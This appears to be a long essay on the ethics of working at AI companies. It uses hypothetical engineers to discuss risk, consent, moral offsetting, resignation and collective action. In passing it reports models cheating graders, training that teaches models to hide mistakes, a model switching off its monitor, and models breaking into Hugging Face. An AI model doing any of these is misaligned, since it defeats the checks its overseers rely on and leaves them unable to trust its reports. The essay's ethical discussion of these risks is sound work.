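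An engineer can't get consent from everyone her work puts at risk. Hansson notes that if every exposed person had a veto, anyone could stop anyone else from driving or heating a house with coal. Some people can choose whether to accept a risk. Leila's customers can leave her editor, and the laboratories can stop buying from Anton. Owen's users agree to let his agent run commands on their computers, but if one of those users attacks a hospital with it, the hospital hasn't consented. The general public hasn't consented to the risk that Ruth's laboratory loses control of a model.

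The benefits are also uneven. Owen charges nothing, so his tool can help a school in a poor country as easily as a bank. Leila's work mainly benefits paying customers, though it also helps others through better software. Ruth's and Anton's work might one day help cure diseases everywhere, but their employers profit much sooner. A company could spread the benefits more evenly by committing part of its profits to people who would otherwise get only the risk.

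Being able to reverse a decision matters most when nobody knows how large the risk is. Leila can withdraw a bad feature within hours. Anton can replace a faulty grader, but a laboratory that has already used it may have to retrain the model. Owen can't recall copies of his agent. Ruth's laboratory can shut down a model it still controls but not a stolen copy, and it can't give back the preparation time it has already used up.

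Where individual consent is impossible, a public authority can decide on people's behalf, as a regulator does when it licenses a power station. In Thomson's example, the town could have made dumping logs permissible by setting aside a road for them, but it hasn't done so if it has never discussed the matter. Similarly, the absence of a law against training a more capable model isn't a public decision to accept the danger. Even if one government explicitly permitted the training, it couldn't decide for people in other countries, and voters can't judge a risk if companies keep the evidence private. These doubts affect Ruth and Anton most. Leila's editor needs no more permission than most software does, and laws against hacking already cover people who attack others with Owen's agent.

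### The case for going ahead

Defenders of the work can accept most of these conditions and argue that the engineers meet them. The benefits reach far beyond paying customers, for example to a patient whose hospital uses a coding agent to repair a dangerous software flaw. The work is lawful, and millions of people choose to use the tools. If Leila withheld a useful feature because of a remote chance of catastrophe, she would be substituting her judgement for theirs. Defenders can add that people who build cars and power stations don't ask everyone they put at risk for consent either.

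Withholding a technology can also leave people to die. The 75-year-old with heart disease already faces a large risk, and a critic who wants to slow AI down owes him a justification too. Critics can reply with Thomson's view that people have a claim not to be harmed by others but no claim to be saved. On that view, Ruth would wrong nobody by declining to speed up a cure. The patient may reasonably find this distinction unconvincing when his life is at stake. It's also less convincing when a critic wants to stop others from developing the cure.

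This defence is strongest for Leila and Owen, whose users want the tools they have now. It is weaker for Ruth, because a programmer who likes today's coding agent hasn't asked a laboratory to build its successors as fast as possible, and may not want it to. Ruth can point to the cures, but she needs to show that they depend on building quickly and that a safer project couldn't produce them.

### Can good deeds cancel the risk?

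An engineer who thinks her work adds to the danger might try to make up for it, which philosophers call moral offsetting. Suppose Ruth's work is expected to cause 5,500 more deaths than it prevents, and she knows a charity that saves one life for every $5,000. (Both figures are invented.) She would have to donate $27.5 million to break even. Even if she could, saving a child from malaria in Malawi would leave a student in Peru whom her work puts at risk in just as much danger as before. Similarly, a surgeon who has saved a hundred patients isn't entitled to kill one.

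Offsetting is more plausible when the harm and the good affect the same risk. Someone who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and immediately removes another tonne leaves the atmosphere as it was. The risk of an AI catastrophe is also shared, so if Ruth adds one microdoom and pays for safety work that removes one, everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe stays the same. The student in Peru then has little to complain about, although Ruth may still be complicit if her laboratory is acting wrongly.

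The amount of work such an offset would take is very uncertain. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and Ruth makes each of them lose 44 minutes, or 0.001 month. One extra month of work by one researcher would replace the lost hours. But regulators and courts lose time too, which she can't replace, and some experiments take just as long however many people work on them. In the most cautious of the three microdoom models in the 2023 post, a safety researcher averts ten microdooms in a career, or one every four years if the career lasts 40. So Ruth might need to do a month of safety work or four years of it. If she wants to be reasonably confident of cancelling the harm, she should plan for at least four years.

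She also has to pay for work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and that work has to reduce the danger in time. It must not speed up capabilities enough to undo the benefit, as some safety research could. Only a limited number of engineers can do this. If 100,000 of them each owed just one month of a safety researcher's work, they would need more than 8,000 researchers for a year, far more than the 1,000 in the example.

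Even if an offset succeeds, the capability work may also have been unnecessary. If Ruth could do the safety work without the capability work, people would be safer than before rather than just no worse off. A promise to donate later might even make her less careful now, much as the Swiss participants may have felt entitled to behave worse after behaving well.

A more dependable option is for Anton to spend part of each week making his graders harder to cheat. The improvement then reaches the same models that his other work makes more capable, at the same time. He can also test part of the effect himself by asking a model to cheat both the old grader and the new one.

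## Whether to stay, change the work, refuse or leave

Anton can make his graders harder to cheat only while he still sells them. Many people at AI companies defend their jobs in a similar way, arguing that by staying they can do good they couldn't do from outside.

Engineers who defend staying usually give one of four reasons. An insider can influence the company's decisions. She can do her own work more carefully than whoever would otherwise have the job. She can learn how frontier models behave, which may help her make them safer later. And she can warn outsiders about dangers they can't see. Whichever reason she relies on, the good she does has to outweigh the risk her ordinary work adds, and the reason is weaker if she could do as much good elsewhere.

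### Testing the case for working inside

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks that pressure from staff, journalists and advocates has achieved a lot with modest effort. One reason he gives is that companies fear employees will be harder to keep if they decide they are working for "the bad guys". But even senior insiders can fail to change a company. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he said that he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but that the company moved so fast that this was nearly impossible.

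An engineer may not need much influence to justify staying. In the earlier estimate, Ruth's work on one project brought dangerous AI forward by 0.001 month. If her objections had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the laboratory delay by a month, and no rival took its place, the expected delay would cancel out the project's effect.

The one-in-a-thousand chance counts only if neither Ruth's replacement nor Ruth herself, working from outside, would have had it. The argument is tempting because almost anyone can imagine having such a chance, but the claim can be checked. If 1,000 colleagues all claim the same chance on every project, together they should cause about one month's delay per project. If several projects go by without a delay of that kind, most of the colleagues have overestimated their influence.

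Anton can best claim to do the job more carefully than a replacement would, since a laboratory can test his grader against a careless one. Ruth may catch a fault in her part of a model by being careful, but this gives regulators and safety researchers no extra time. She also learns things that few outsiders can, such as which training methods teach a model to hide its mistakes. Leila learns how programmers review AI-written code, which could help people supervise today's agents but is little help in controlling a superintelligence.

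Warning outsiders is easier than it used to be. In a 2024 letter quoted by VentureBeat, current and former AI company employees complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. In September 2026, several people spoke openly without resigning. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Leila has little confidential information of this kind to reveal, and anyone can already read Owen's code.

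The case for working inside an AI company is stronger for a safety researcher than for Ruth. A researcher who tests a model for deception does good by doing her job. Ruth's job is to make the next model more capable, so any good she does through influence or warnings is separate from that job and has to make up for the risk it adds.

### A debate with assigned sides

In *Debate*, on the online forum LessWrong, Ben and Lawrence argued over whether it is ever ethical to work for a company that advances AI capabilities. Ben was randomly assigned to argue that it is, and Lawrence that it isn't. They spent under two hours looking for the strongest arguments and warned that these weren't necessarily their own views. Both took for granted that the companies risk human extinction or a permanent takeover by AI.

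Ben gave four grounds for joining. First, someone might have a concrete plan for preventing the catastrophe, and Ben thought even a 10% chance of success would be enough. Second, someone with a strong character might join a corrupt institution to limit the damage. Third, such a person might rise through its ranks and resign dramatically when it did something especially bad. Fourth, a senior person might use the position to tell the public that the technology could kill everyone and that somebody has to stop the company.

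Ben's last reason was that keeping power may sometimes be worthwhile even without a plan, so that at least some of the people in charge oppose the catastrophe. He was reluctant to endorse this when extinction is at stake. If many opponents of a project join it to moderate it, they end up doing much of its work. He suggested that people who oppose an organisation should never supply 5% or more of its resources.

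Lawrence mostly accepted these four grounds in principle but replied that hardly anyone meets them. He guessed that perhaps fewer than ten of the thousands of people who had joined a laboratory citing safety fitted any of them. He argued that pay and status attract more people than ethics alone would justify, so someone who claims an ethical reason should be suspicious of it. He made his own exception for researchers who need access to private models or enormous computing power, are free to choose their research, and don't care much about money or their colleagues' approval, but he thought almost nobody meets all three conditions.

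They also disagreed about what else these people could do. Ben guessed that AI companies employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and that outside organisations had no room for that many. Most would have to "go home", by which he meant taking an ordinary job at another technology or trading company. Lawrence saw more opportunities outside. Even if Ben is right, Ruth wouldn't necessarily have reason to stay. If her work makes a catastrophe more likely on balance, going home and doing nothing about AI would be an improvement.

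Anton comes closer than Ruth to satisfying Ben's first ground, because a grader that is harder to cheat is a concrete mechanism. Its chance of preventing a catastrophe is far below 10%, but Anton adds so little to the danger that 10% is too high a standard for him. Ben's requirement of a mechanism is more useful than the 10% threshold, since it rules out engineers who hope to do some good inside but can't say how.

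### Carlsmith's reasons and reservations

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He gave some weight to the objection that better instructions wouldn't help much because most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey them. But he thought that a model could also do great harm by following flawed instructions, and that his background suited the work. He also wanted to see up close an industry he had written about from a distance for years.

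Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he says this isn't "a decisive crux" for him. He gives more weight to whether his own work there would do good. In a footnote he adds that good results may not be enough, because a person might still have a duty not to take part, or might have to consider what would happen if everyone who reasons the same way made the same choice. He doesn't try to settle this. He relies instead on a fairly strong intuition that it is right for some people he knows to work at AI companies. That intuition is weak evidence, since most people think well of their friends' choices.

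His general point is still correct. An army doctor can do good in an unjust war, but that doesn't excuse the gunner, and Ruth's work is closer to the gunner's.

Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He prefers a world with Anthropic to one without it, but says a fair comparison must include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's safety talent, and that his joining the company will make people trust it more than they should. He expects his colleagues to influence him, and hasn't promised to resist every change of mind.

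He also negotiated terms before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't do the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. Most engineers have less bargaining power than a well-known philosopher, but Ruth could at least ask about these terms before signing.

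Carlsmith hoped an AI company would, among other good things, support the right kind of regulation. Wiblin reports that Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal law in 2026 that casts doubt on that hope. By his account, the government could have stopped the training of a dangerous model only by proving its case to one court in Washington, and any order to stop would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. This is a critic's reading of a leaked draft, but it's the kind of evidence that should affect someone who joined for Carlsmith's reasons.

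### What 11 advisers said in 2022

For *Anonymous advice*, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities, and eleven answered. The charity chose people it knew had different views, so their arguments are more informative than a count of who was for and against. They wrote in 2022, before coding agents did much AI research.

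Several of them worried most about publication. One told readers to work only where the research would stay private: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Another thought that public work on the main bottlenecks to advanced AI was probably, though not obviously, harmful, and that loosely related work deserved less scrutiny. On this advice, Leila has little to worry about, but Owen has more because he publishes everything. But secrecy protects people less than it did in 2022. Ruth's laboratory can use her improvement to build the next model even if it never publishes her work.

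The advisers disagreed about junior jobs. One thought the good from what a junior engineer learns probably outweighs the harm from her contribution to capabilities, but that senior jobs such as raising money or generating excitement are likely to be bad unless she really trusts the laboratory. Another favoured junior jobs for learning, but thought only someone very senior should take a job to lobby for safety. A third pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only about 1/6,000. A fourth answered this kind of argument by saying that the field is small and its best engineers account for a large part of its progress.

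These views are easier to reconcile than they look, because an engineer who isn't yet good at the job does little harm while she learns. But this argument weakens as she improves. If Ruth took her job to learn skills for safety research and is still there after five promotions, she needs another reason to stay.

Some people also say that safety researchers need more capable models to study. One adviser agreed in part, but gave the example of a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without human-level AI and 10 years with it. If people had only five years between building such AI and losing control of it, they would have to start on the problem well beforehand, and getting the AI sooner would make things worse.

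Even the advisers who were open to these jobs worried that people who took them would change their minds for bad reasons. One wouldn't have been surprised if someone joined a laboratory to learn, made friends there, came to admire the systems and ended up thinking the danger was exaggerated, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. This adviser suggested keeping friends who worry about AI and continuing to read new work on the risks. Another recommended spending time outside the laboratories.

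Another suggestion was to spend at least 95% of working time doing the job well and the rest questioning the company's decisions, because managers listen more to high performers. That is sensible advice for someone who tests models for faults, but Ruth would earn her managers' attention by speeding up the work she objects to.

### Could safety work at these companies do harm too?

Some critics think that moving to a laboratory's safety team is no solution. One online post argues that technical safety research at these companies does net harm, because a company can use the research to look responsible and avoid stricter rules, and because well-meaning advisers send it excellent engineers who end up improving its products. One of the 80,000 Hours advisers made the related point that a real gain in safety can be dangerous if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held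 back.

In *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, an exchange about that argument, the critic considers employees who plan to resist once the company's politics improve or the danger becomes clearer, and asks, "If not now, when?" The critic thinks competition is making the politics worse.

The critic is right that safety researchers can strengthen a company they distrust. But to show that their work does net harm, the critic also has to show that the company would move more slowly without them. It might instead release models with fewer tests. Whether their work does net harm could also depend on how many safety staff the company already has. The first ten may be the only people who would catch a serious fault, while the hundredth may improve the company's reputation more than its safety checks. One researcher who has talked to many people who left AI companies usually advises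 against leaving a company with very few safety staff, although this depends on the person's skills.

### Changing or refusing part of the work

An engineer who doesn't want to leave can change what she works on. Leila could move from helping users accept changes faster to helping them notice bad ones. Ruth could ask to work on testing whether a model cheats. Her laboratory would probably give her old tasks to someone else, so the main gain would come from the testing she does rather than the capability work she stops doing.

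Refusing a particular project is more confrontational. If Anton's employer wants a set of tasks that train models to break into computers, he can refuse to build them. A colleague may build them anyway, but Anton has to give a reason, and his manager now knows that the next request may cause trouble too. A refusal has the most effect when few people could do the job or when others are likely to refuse too.

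Refusal has the least effect when an engineer turns down a small, alarming part of a project and continues with the rest. Suppose Ruth won't work on letting a model act without human approval, but spends the year making the same model better at long programming tasks. Someone else adds the missing feature in two weeks, and Ruth's work contributes most of what makes that feature dangerous.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

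Ben's most practical suggestion was a personal board. Before joining a company, an engineer would choose three people to check in with every quarter and agree to quit if two of them told her to. She could also publish a list of things that would make her leave. Ben proposed himself, Lawrence and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, as board members. He thought a company's refusal to hire someone with such a board would be a sign that nobody could work there ethically.

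Lawrence doubted that people would agree to this or get hired if they did. He called such tripwires "pretty fake", because few people make explicit commitments and, he thought, few of those people keep them. Neither had any data, but both agreed that it would be worth testing. An explicit commitment is at least harder for an engineer to deny later, and it works better if she can check whether the condition has been met.

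| Engineer | Promise that is easy to reinterpret | Condition that is easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Leave if the laboratory becomes reckless | Leave if it releases a model over its safety team's written objection |
| Anton | Avoid irresponsible buyers | Stop supplying a laboratory that keeps using a grader after he reports that models cheat it |
| Leila | Leave if the laboratories go too far | Leave if her company still buys from a laboratory six months after it drops a published safety commitment |
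| Owen | Stop if people misuse the agent | Stop releasing new versions if someone uses it in a serious attack and he can't add a safeguard within a month |

An engineer who promises to leave if her company breaks its safety policy should keep a copy of the policy as it stood when she made the promise, because the company may rewrite the policy instead of breaking it. Carlsmith notes that critics have accused Anthropic of quietly weakening commitments in its policy. He hadn't investigated the accusation in detail, but he thought it showed the limits of voluntary rules.

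She also needs savings, and a board member who owns shares in her employer isn't much use to her.

### Rotblat and Coxon

A commenter on the debate between Ben and Lawrence thought he would have joined the Manhattan Project because its scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined for that reason. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt, he asked to leave, and he had left by the end of the year. People usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience.

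Rotblat worked on the bomb because he feared Germany would get it first, and he noticed when that reason no longer held. Many AI engineers also say that they work on a dangerous technology because a worse rival would otherwise get it first. They should be able to say what would make this false, such as a slowdown agreement that inspectors can verify. If nothing could make it false, they are doing the work for some other reason.

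Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project in late 1944 didn't stop the United States from bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following August. He had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he couldn't use his departure to persuade them. He had more influence later through the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

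Jacob Coxon left much more publicly. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI earlier that year, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he found the company's efforts sincere but came to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. If he is right, a company's better safety practices can't be enough to justify working there.

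Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon accepted that his resignation wouldn't slow the race by itself, but it did affect other people. A New York Times report carried by the Irish Times quotes an Anthropic employee who told colleagues, "It's what we've all been saying." Staff at several companies urged their executives to pause, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly voiced their own fears. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed.

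Coxon didn't cause all of this, because staff had been organising since the Hugging Face break-in in July. But what he said probably mattered more than the work he withdrew, so we can learn little from counting departures. The researcher who talked to people leaving AI companies over safety found that most hadn't criticised their employers afterwards. They had usually left because they disliked working there and thought they could do better research elsewhere.

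In an open letter in October, Yoshua Bengio urged AI researchers who put safety first to leave frontier companies (*Bengio*, 2026). Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's models, admitted that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports a global pause but objects to campaigns that focus mainly on telling individuals and companies to stop on their own. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He also thought the practical differences between the two positions were smaller than they looked.

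Mowshowitz assigns the burden of proof correctly in Ruth's case. It's less clear that his rule covers Leila, since a code editor won't kill anyone and she contributes mainly through her company's payments.

None of the best-known resignations of 2026 came from someone whose main job was building coding tools. Coxon worked on pretraining and Robinson on transparency. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left early in the year, warning that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, instead signed a petition in July, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*.

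### Acting with other staff

The petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026), and the total later passed 1,300. At an earlier count, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so many employees felt that signing by name was risky, or at least not worthwhile, even though some of their bosses had signed.

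Someone like Cherny could sign the petition without changing his work, because it called for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. That helps explain why so many senior people signed, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of what an engineer would give up. The tools the petition called for could still matter a great deal, because companies can't keep an agreement to slow down if they can't check on one another.

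Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The coalition wants workers to have more power over their employers, and its aims include stronger safeguards and helping workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin suggested that people who stay should ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

By November, the Coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. Alexander argues there that AI researchers have unusual bargaining power. If Ruth walks out alone, her laboratory can replace her, but it would struggle to replace a dozen leading researchers at once. US law protects even two workers who act together over their working conditions, and he thinks many safety issues qualify, such as whistleblower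 protections or the size of safety teams. Workers who strike over anything else can lose that protection, and a company can hire replacements during a strike.

Joint action could also weaken the excuse that a rival would do the same work. In Alexander's example, OpenAI's managers tell researchers to adopt a model design that is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise adopt it first. The researchers ask Anthropic's researchers whether they would strike if Anthropic tried it. If both groups refuse, neither company has to fear that the other will adopt the design first. Alexander accepts that this coordination might be borderline legal, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still adopt the design.

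The most advanced attempt to form a union is at Google DeepMind in London, where the main concern is military work rather than loss of control. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that two unions applied on 12 November for official help in triggering a ballot. The company said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that about 1,200 employees would soon vote. The organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. That right would become a term of employment, so refusing would no longer be only an individual act of conscience.

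Sofia Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind, stayed an extra year to help organise before resigning in October over the company's military work. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes her as saying, "We should have gone on strike this year." She had concluded that petitions weren't enough.

The results for AI safety were mixed by December. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training, partly in response to staff concerns and the break-ins by their models. Amodei promised to bring in outside evaluators, and METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that an outside group can gain access to a laboratory. But OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, and Alexander was still urging staff in November to demand a deadline for the evaluators. By his account, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in October over a leak they probably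 weren't responsible for. If so, other employees have reason to think speaking up alone is dangerous.

### Which choice suits which engineer

Ruth has the weakest case for carrying on as she is. If she thinks her work is harmful on balance, she should stop, either by moving to a safety team or by leaving. She could reasonably stay a little longer for something specific, such as a joint refusal her colleagues are about to make, if she sets a deadline for it. If she can't tell whether her work does more harm than good, a reasonable minimum would be to write down what would make her leave and to consult a board of sceptical friends.

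Resigning would make less sense for Anton if his graders are better than his competitors'. He can test whether they are, and he can refuse the hacking tasks. His employer serves several laboratories, so he and his colleagues could also insist on the same standard for all of them, which no single laboratory's staff can do.

Leila would achieve little by quitting over payments that her company would keep making without her. She could do more by persuading it to buy from the laboratory with the better safety record, since a large customer's choice can affect a supplier.

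Owen has no employer to bargain with or resign from, but he controls the account that sends updates to everyone who uses his agent. If he leaves and gives that account to the first volunteer, a careless successor could remove his safeguards from thousands of computers overnight. He would do better to find a maintainer he trusts, or to close the project to further changes and tell users why.

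## How to respond to a colleague who raises the concern

If Ruth stays at her laboratory, she will probably have to explain her decision to colleagues who think she should leave. Nadia, who tests models for deception there, might ask her over lunch, "Doesn't your work frighten you?" Nadia could mean several things by this, and a good answer depends on which one she means.

### What the colleague may want

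| What the colleague is doing | What she might say | What she needs in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a view | "How likely do you think a catastrophe is?" | An honest estimate, including how unsure it is |
| Disputing a fact | "Your tool helps capabilities more than safety" | The evidence, or a correction |
| Accusing | "You shouldn't be doing this job" | A defence of the work, or an admission |
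| Seeking support | "I haven't slept properly since Hugging Face" | Time and attention |
| Reporting a danger | "The new model switched off its monitor last night" | Action the same day |

A report of a specific danger comes first. If Nadia has seen a model switch off its monitor, Ruth should help get the evidence to someone who can stop the model, record who knows, and check later that somebody acted, before discussing whether AI is dangerous in general. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several early signs before its models broke into Hugging Face, so it isn't safe to assume a warning has already reached the right person.

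It's also easy to mistake fear for an argument. Someone losing sleep over the risk rarely feels better after hearing that her estimate of it is too high. An accusation can also come from fear, so Ruth can ask whether Nadia wants to argue about the job or is worried about something in particular. If Nadia does want to accuse her, Ruth owes her an answer, because Nadia is one of the people Ruth's work puts at risk.

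### "You're killing people in expectation"

Suppose Nadia says that Ruth is "killing people in expectation". She means that Ruth's work is net harmful in expectation. Ruth could reply:

"I agree that AI could kill everyone, and that my work speeds up its development a little. I doubt the lost time does as much harm as you think. I'd guess that losing a month of preparation adds about 0.02 percentage points to the risk, and I think getting cures sooner outweighs any increase below about 0.03 points. I'm only about 60% sure the increase is below that. If your team had to drop tests because a release came early, I'd think the lost time mattered more. Has that happened?"

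Ruth acknowledges the points she agrees with, so she and her colleague don't spend lunch arguing about them, and finds the premise they disagree about. She says how confident she is in her view. She also names something that would change her mind, and asks the person most likely to have seen it whether they have.

Her reply is still mistaken, and because she gave numbers, Nadia can show her where. Nadia asks how much a lost month adds in the 40% of cases where Ruth is wrong. Ruth says perhaps 0.1 points. Her average is then

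0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.052,

which is well above 0.03. In the earlier example, where Ruth's project brings AI forward by 0.001 month, that means about 4,200 expected deaths against 2,500 lives saved. By her own estimates, the project does more harm than good. She hadn't noticed because "60% sure" sounded like a majority in favour.

Ruth can admit that her numbers don't support what she said without resigning immediately. She can promise to check the 0.1 and talk to Nadia again on Friday. If she has cut it to 0.04 by then, which would put her just below the line, she should have a reason for the change. Otherwise Nadia can fairly suspect that Ruth chose the number to get that result.

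Ruth could also object to the word "killing". Her project has about a one-in-two-million chance of making the difference between survival and catastrophe, and people don't usually call that killing. The objection is reasonable, like the objection to calling laboratory staff "evil". But if she makes it first, they will probably spend the whole lunch on the word and never get to the number.

### Replies that avoid the question

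Ruth might have answered that doctors love the new model. The benefits matter, but mentioning them without comparing them with the harm changes the subject.

Ruth might have said that Nadia only talks this way because the safety team wants a bigger budget. That could be true, and Nadia's estimate of the risk could still be right. Ruth has a salary to protect too, so if a motive were enough to dismiss someone's view, hers would also have to be dismissed.

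An appeal to authority is harder to judge, because people have to rely on experts for much of what they believe. "Dario Amodei has thought about this more than we have" is a bad reply, because others who have thought about it just as long disagree with him. Citing METR's finding that the July models posed little catastrophic risk would be better, because METR examined evidence. But an expert's finding helps only if it concerns the premise in dispute, and METR was assessing the danger from particular models, while Nadia's complaint is about lost time.

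"Someone else would do it" is relevant but incomplete, because it makes Ruth's effect smaller without changing whether that effect is good or bad.

### How the critic can argue badly

Nadia can make similar mistakes. She might multiply 8 billion people by a 10% chance of extinction and accuse Ruth of causing 800 million deaths, as if Ruth were building AI alone. She might count the expected deaths and leave out the patients. Or she might mistake Ruth's sincere disagreement for indifference.

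A critic can also make her accusation impossible to answer. If Nadia takes Ruth's calm as a sign of a numbed conscience and her distress as a sign of guilt, no response can count in Ruth's favour. Nadia should be as ready as Ruth to say what would change her mind, such as evidence that the safety team finishes its tests no matter how early a release comes.

If Nadia makes the accusation in front of Ruth's whole team and demands an answer on the spot, Ruth is more likely to defend herself than to reconsider. Once they have discussed it fully, Ruth doesn't have to repeat the argument whenever Nadia raises it, unless one of them has learned something new.

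### Moral disengagement and resentment

The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement explains how people with ordinary moral standards can do harm without feeling guilty. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) argues that moral standards restrain people only when something activates them, and that there are many ways to keep them inactive. *Selective Moral Disengagement* (Bandura, 2002) lists the main ones. People describe harmful conduct as honourable, give it a harmless name or compare it with something worse. They pass responsibility to others or spread it across a group. They play down the damage, and they blame or dehumanise the victims.

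An AI engineer could easily do almost everything Bandura describes. She might call her work "benchmark progress", say that the executives decide on releases, and add that another laboratory is more reckless. But Bandura was writing about inhumanities, which hardly anyone doubts are wrong, whereas Ruth and Nadia disagree about whether Ruth's work is wrong.

Some of the excuses on Bandura's list can also be true. If Anton says that a competitor would sell worse graders, Nadia might recognise one of those excuses, the comparison with something worse. But Anton can test both graders, and if his is harder to cheat, his reason is a good one, even though it is also comforting. The list is therefore more useful to Ruth and Anton for examining their own thinking than to Nadia for winning an argument.

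Researchers have also studied how people react to someone who refuses on principle. For *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2011), Minson and Monin asked 47 meat-eating students for three words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more a student expected vegetarians to feel morally superior to meat-eaters, the more negative the student's words were (a correlation of −0.52).

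A correlation can't show which came first, so Minson and Monin ran an experiment with 255 students. Half thought about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians, and the other half rated them first. Those who had first imagined being judged gave slightly harsher ratings, 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers were worse.

In a follow-up with 67 people, 24 of them vegetarians, meat-eaters overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. On a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), they expected a rating of −1.14, but vegetarians gave −0.33. Ruth may likewise think that Nadia despises her when Nadia only thinks she is mistaken. If so, Nadia should tell Ruth that she disagrees with her but doesn't despise her.

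Surprisingly, the group that had first imagined being judged ended the experiment, if anything, a little less keen to defend eating meat than the other group, even though within each group the harshest critics of vegetarians were also the keenest on meat. Minson and Monin suggest that people who have already criticized the person making an argument may feel less need to attack the argument itself, though they call this speculative. It's at least a reason for Nadia not to give up after one hostile reply.

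The evidence is mixed on whether taking part in something makes people resent those who refuse. In an earlier set of experiments, *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) found that people who had given a speech against their own views disliked someone who refused to do so on principle, while uninvolved observers preferred the person who refused. They found the same pattern with a task that steered people towards accusing a Black suspect of burglary. But FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists two attempts to replicate this work, both of which failed. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) also describe the literature as divided, since research on punishment suggests that a moral objection can strengthen shared values and win observers' approval.

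None of these studies involved AI engineers. The vegetarian studies used students, whose income didn't depend on eating meat, and most vegetarians don't accuse their friends of killing people. The reaction at an AI laboratory could be much stronger, or it could be weaker because many of Nadia's colleagues already share her fear. The research gives Ruth a reason to wait a day before deciding that Nadia is self-righteous, but it doesn't show whether Nadia is right.

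### Six questions that annoyed some readers

In a 2026 online post, a psychology professor and an AI professor asked AI researchers six questions. Do they have red lines that would make them quit or make some other sacrifice? Have they written these down and shared them? Do they resist moral disengagement? Do they look into what their company is doing? Do they speak up inside the company, and do they speak up outside it?

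Most of this is sensible, and the first two questions resemble the advance commitments Ben suggested. The trouble began with the third, where the professors asked readers to practise "neutral" words, such as "company" instead of "lab" and "AI system" instead of "AI model". They described capability research as helping to build systems that may displace workers, manipulate users or heighten existential risk. They also treated "At least I care about alignment" as a typical excuse among researchers.

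One reader, who doesn't work on capabilities, liked the first two questions but was "nothing but annoyed" by the rest. They objected that the recommended words had the professors' conclusion built into them, and that the post treated disagreement as a personal flaw. One commenter described a growing bias against the professors' view and worried about it, because bad arguments for a view shouldn't make anyone believe it less.

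Another reader disagreed with many of the new labels but defended the idea behind them. This reader thought the professors were writing for people who already shared their view, and warning them not to pick up language that implies a different one. The reader compared this to noticing that an employer calls its staff "people" when it is being kind and "resources" when it isn't.

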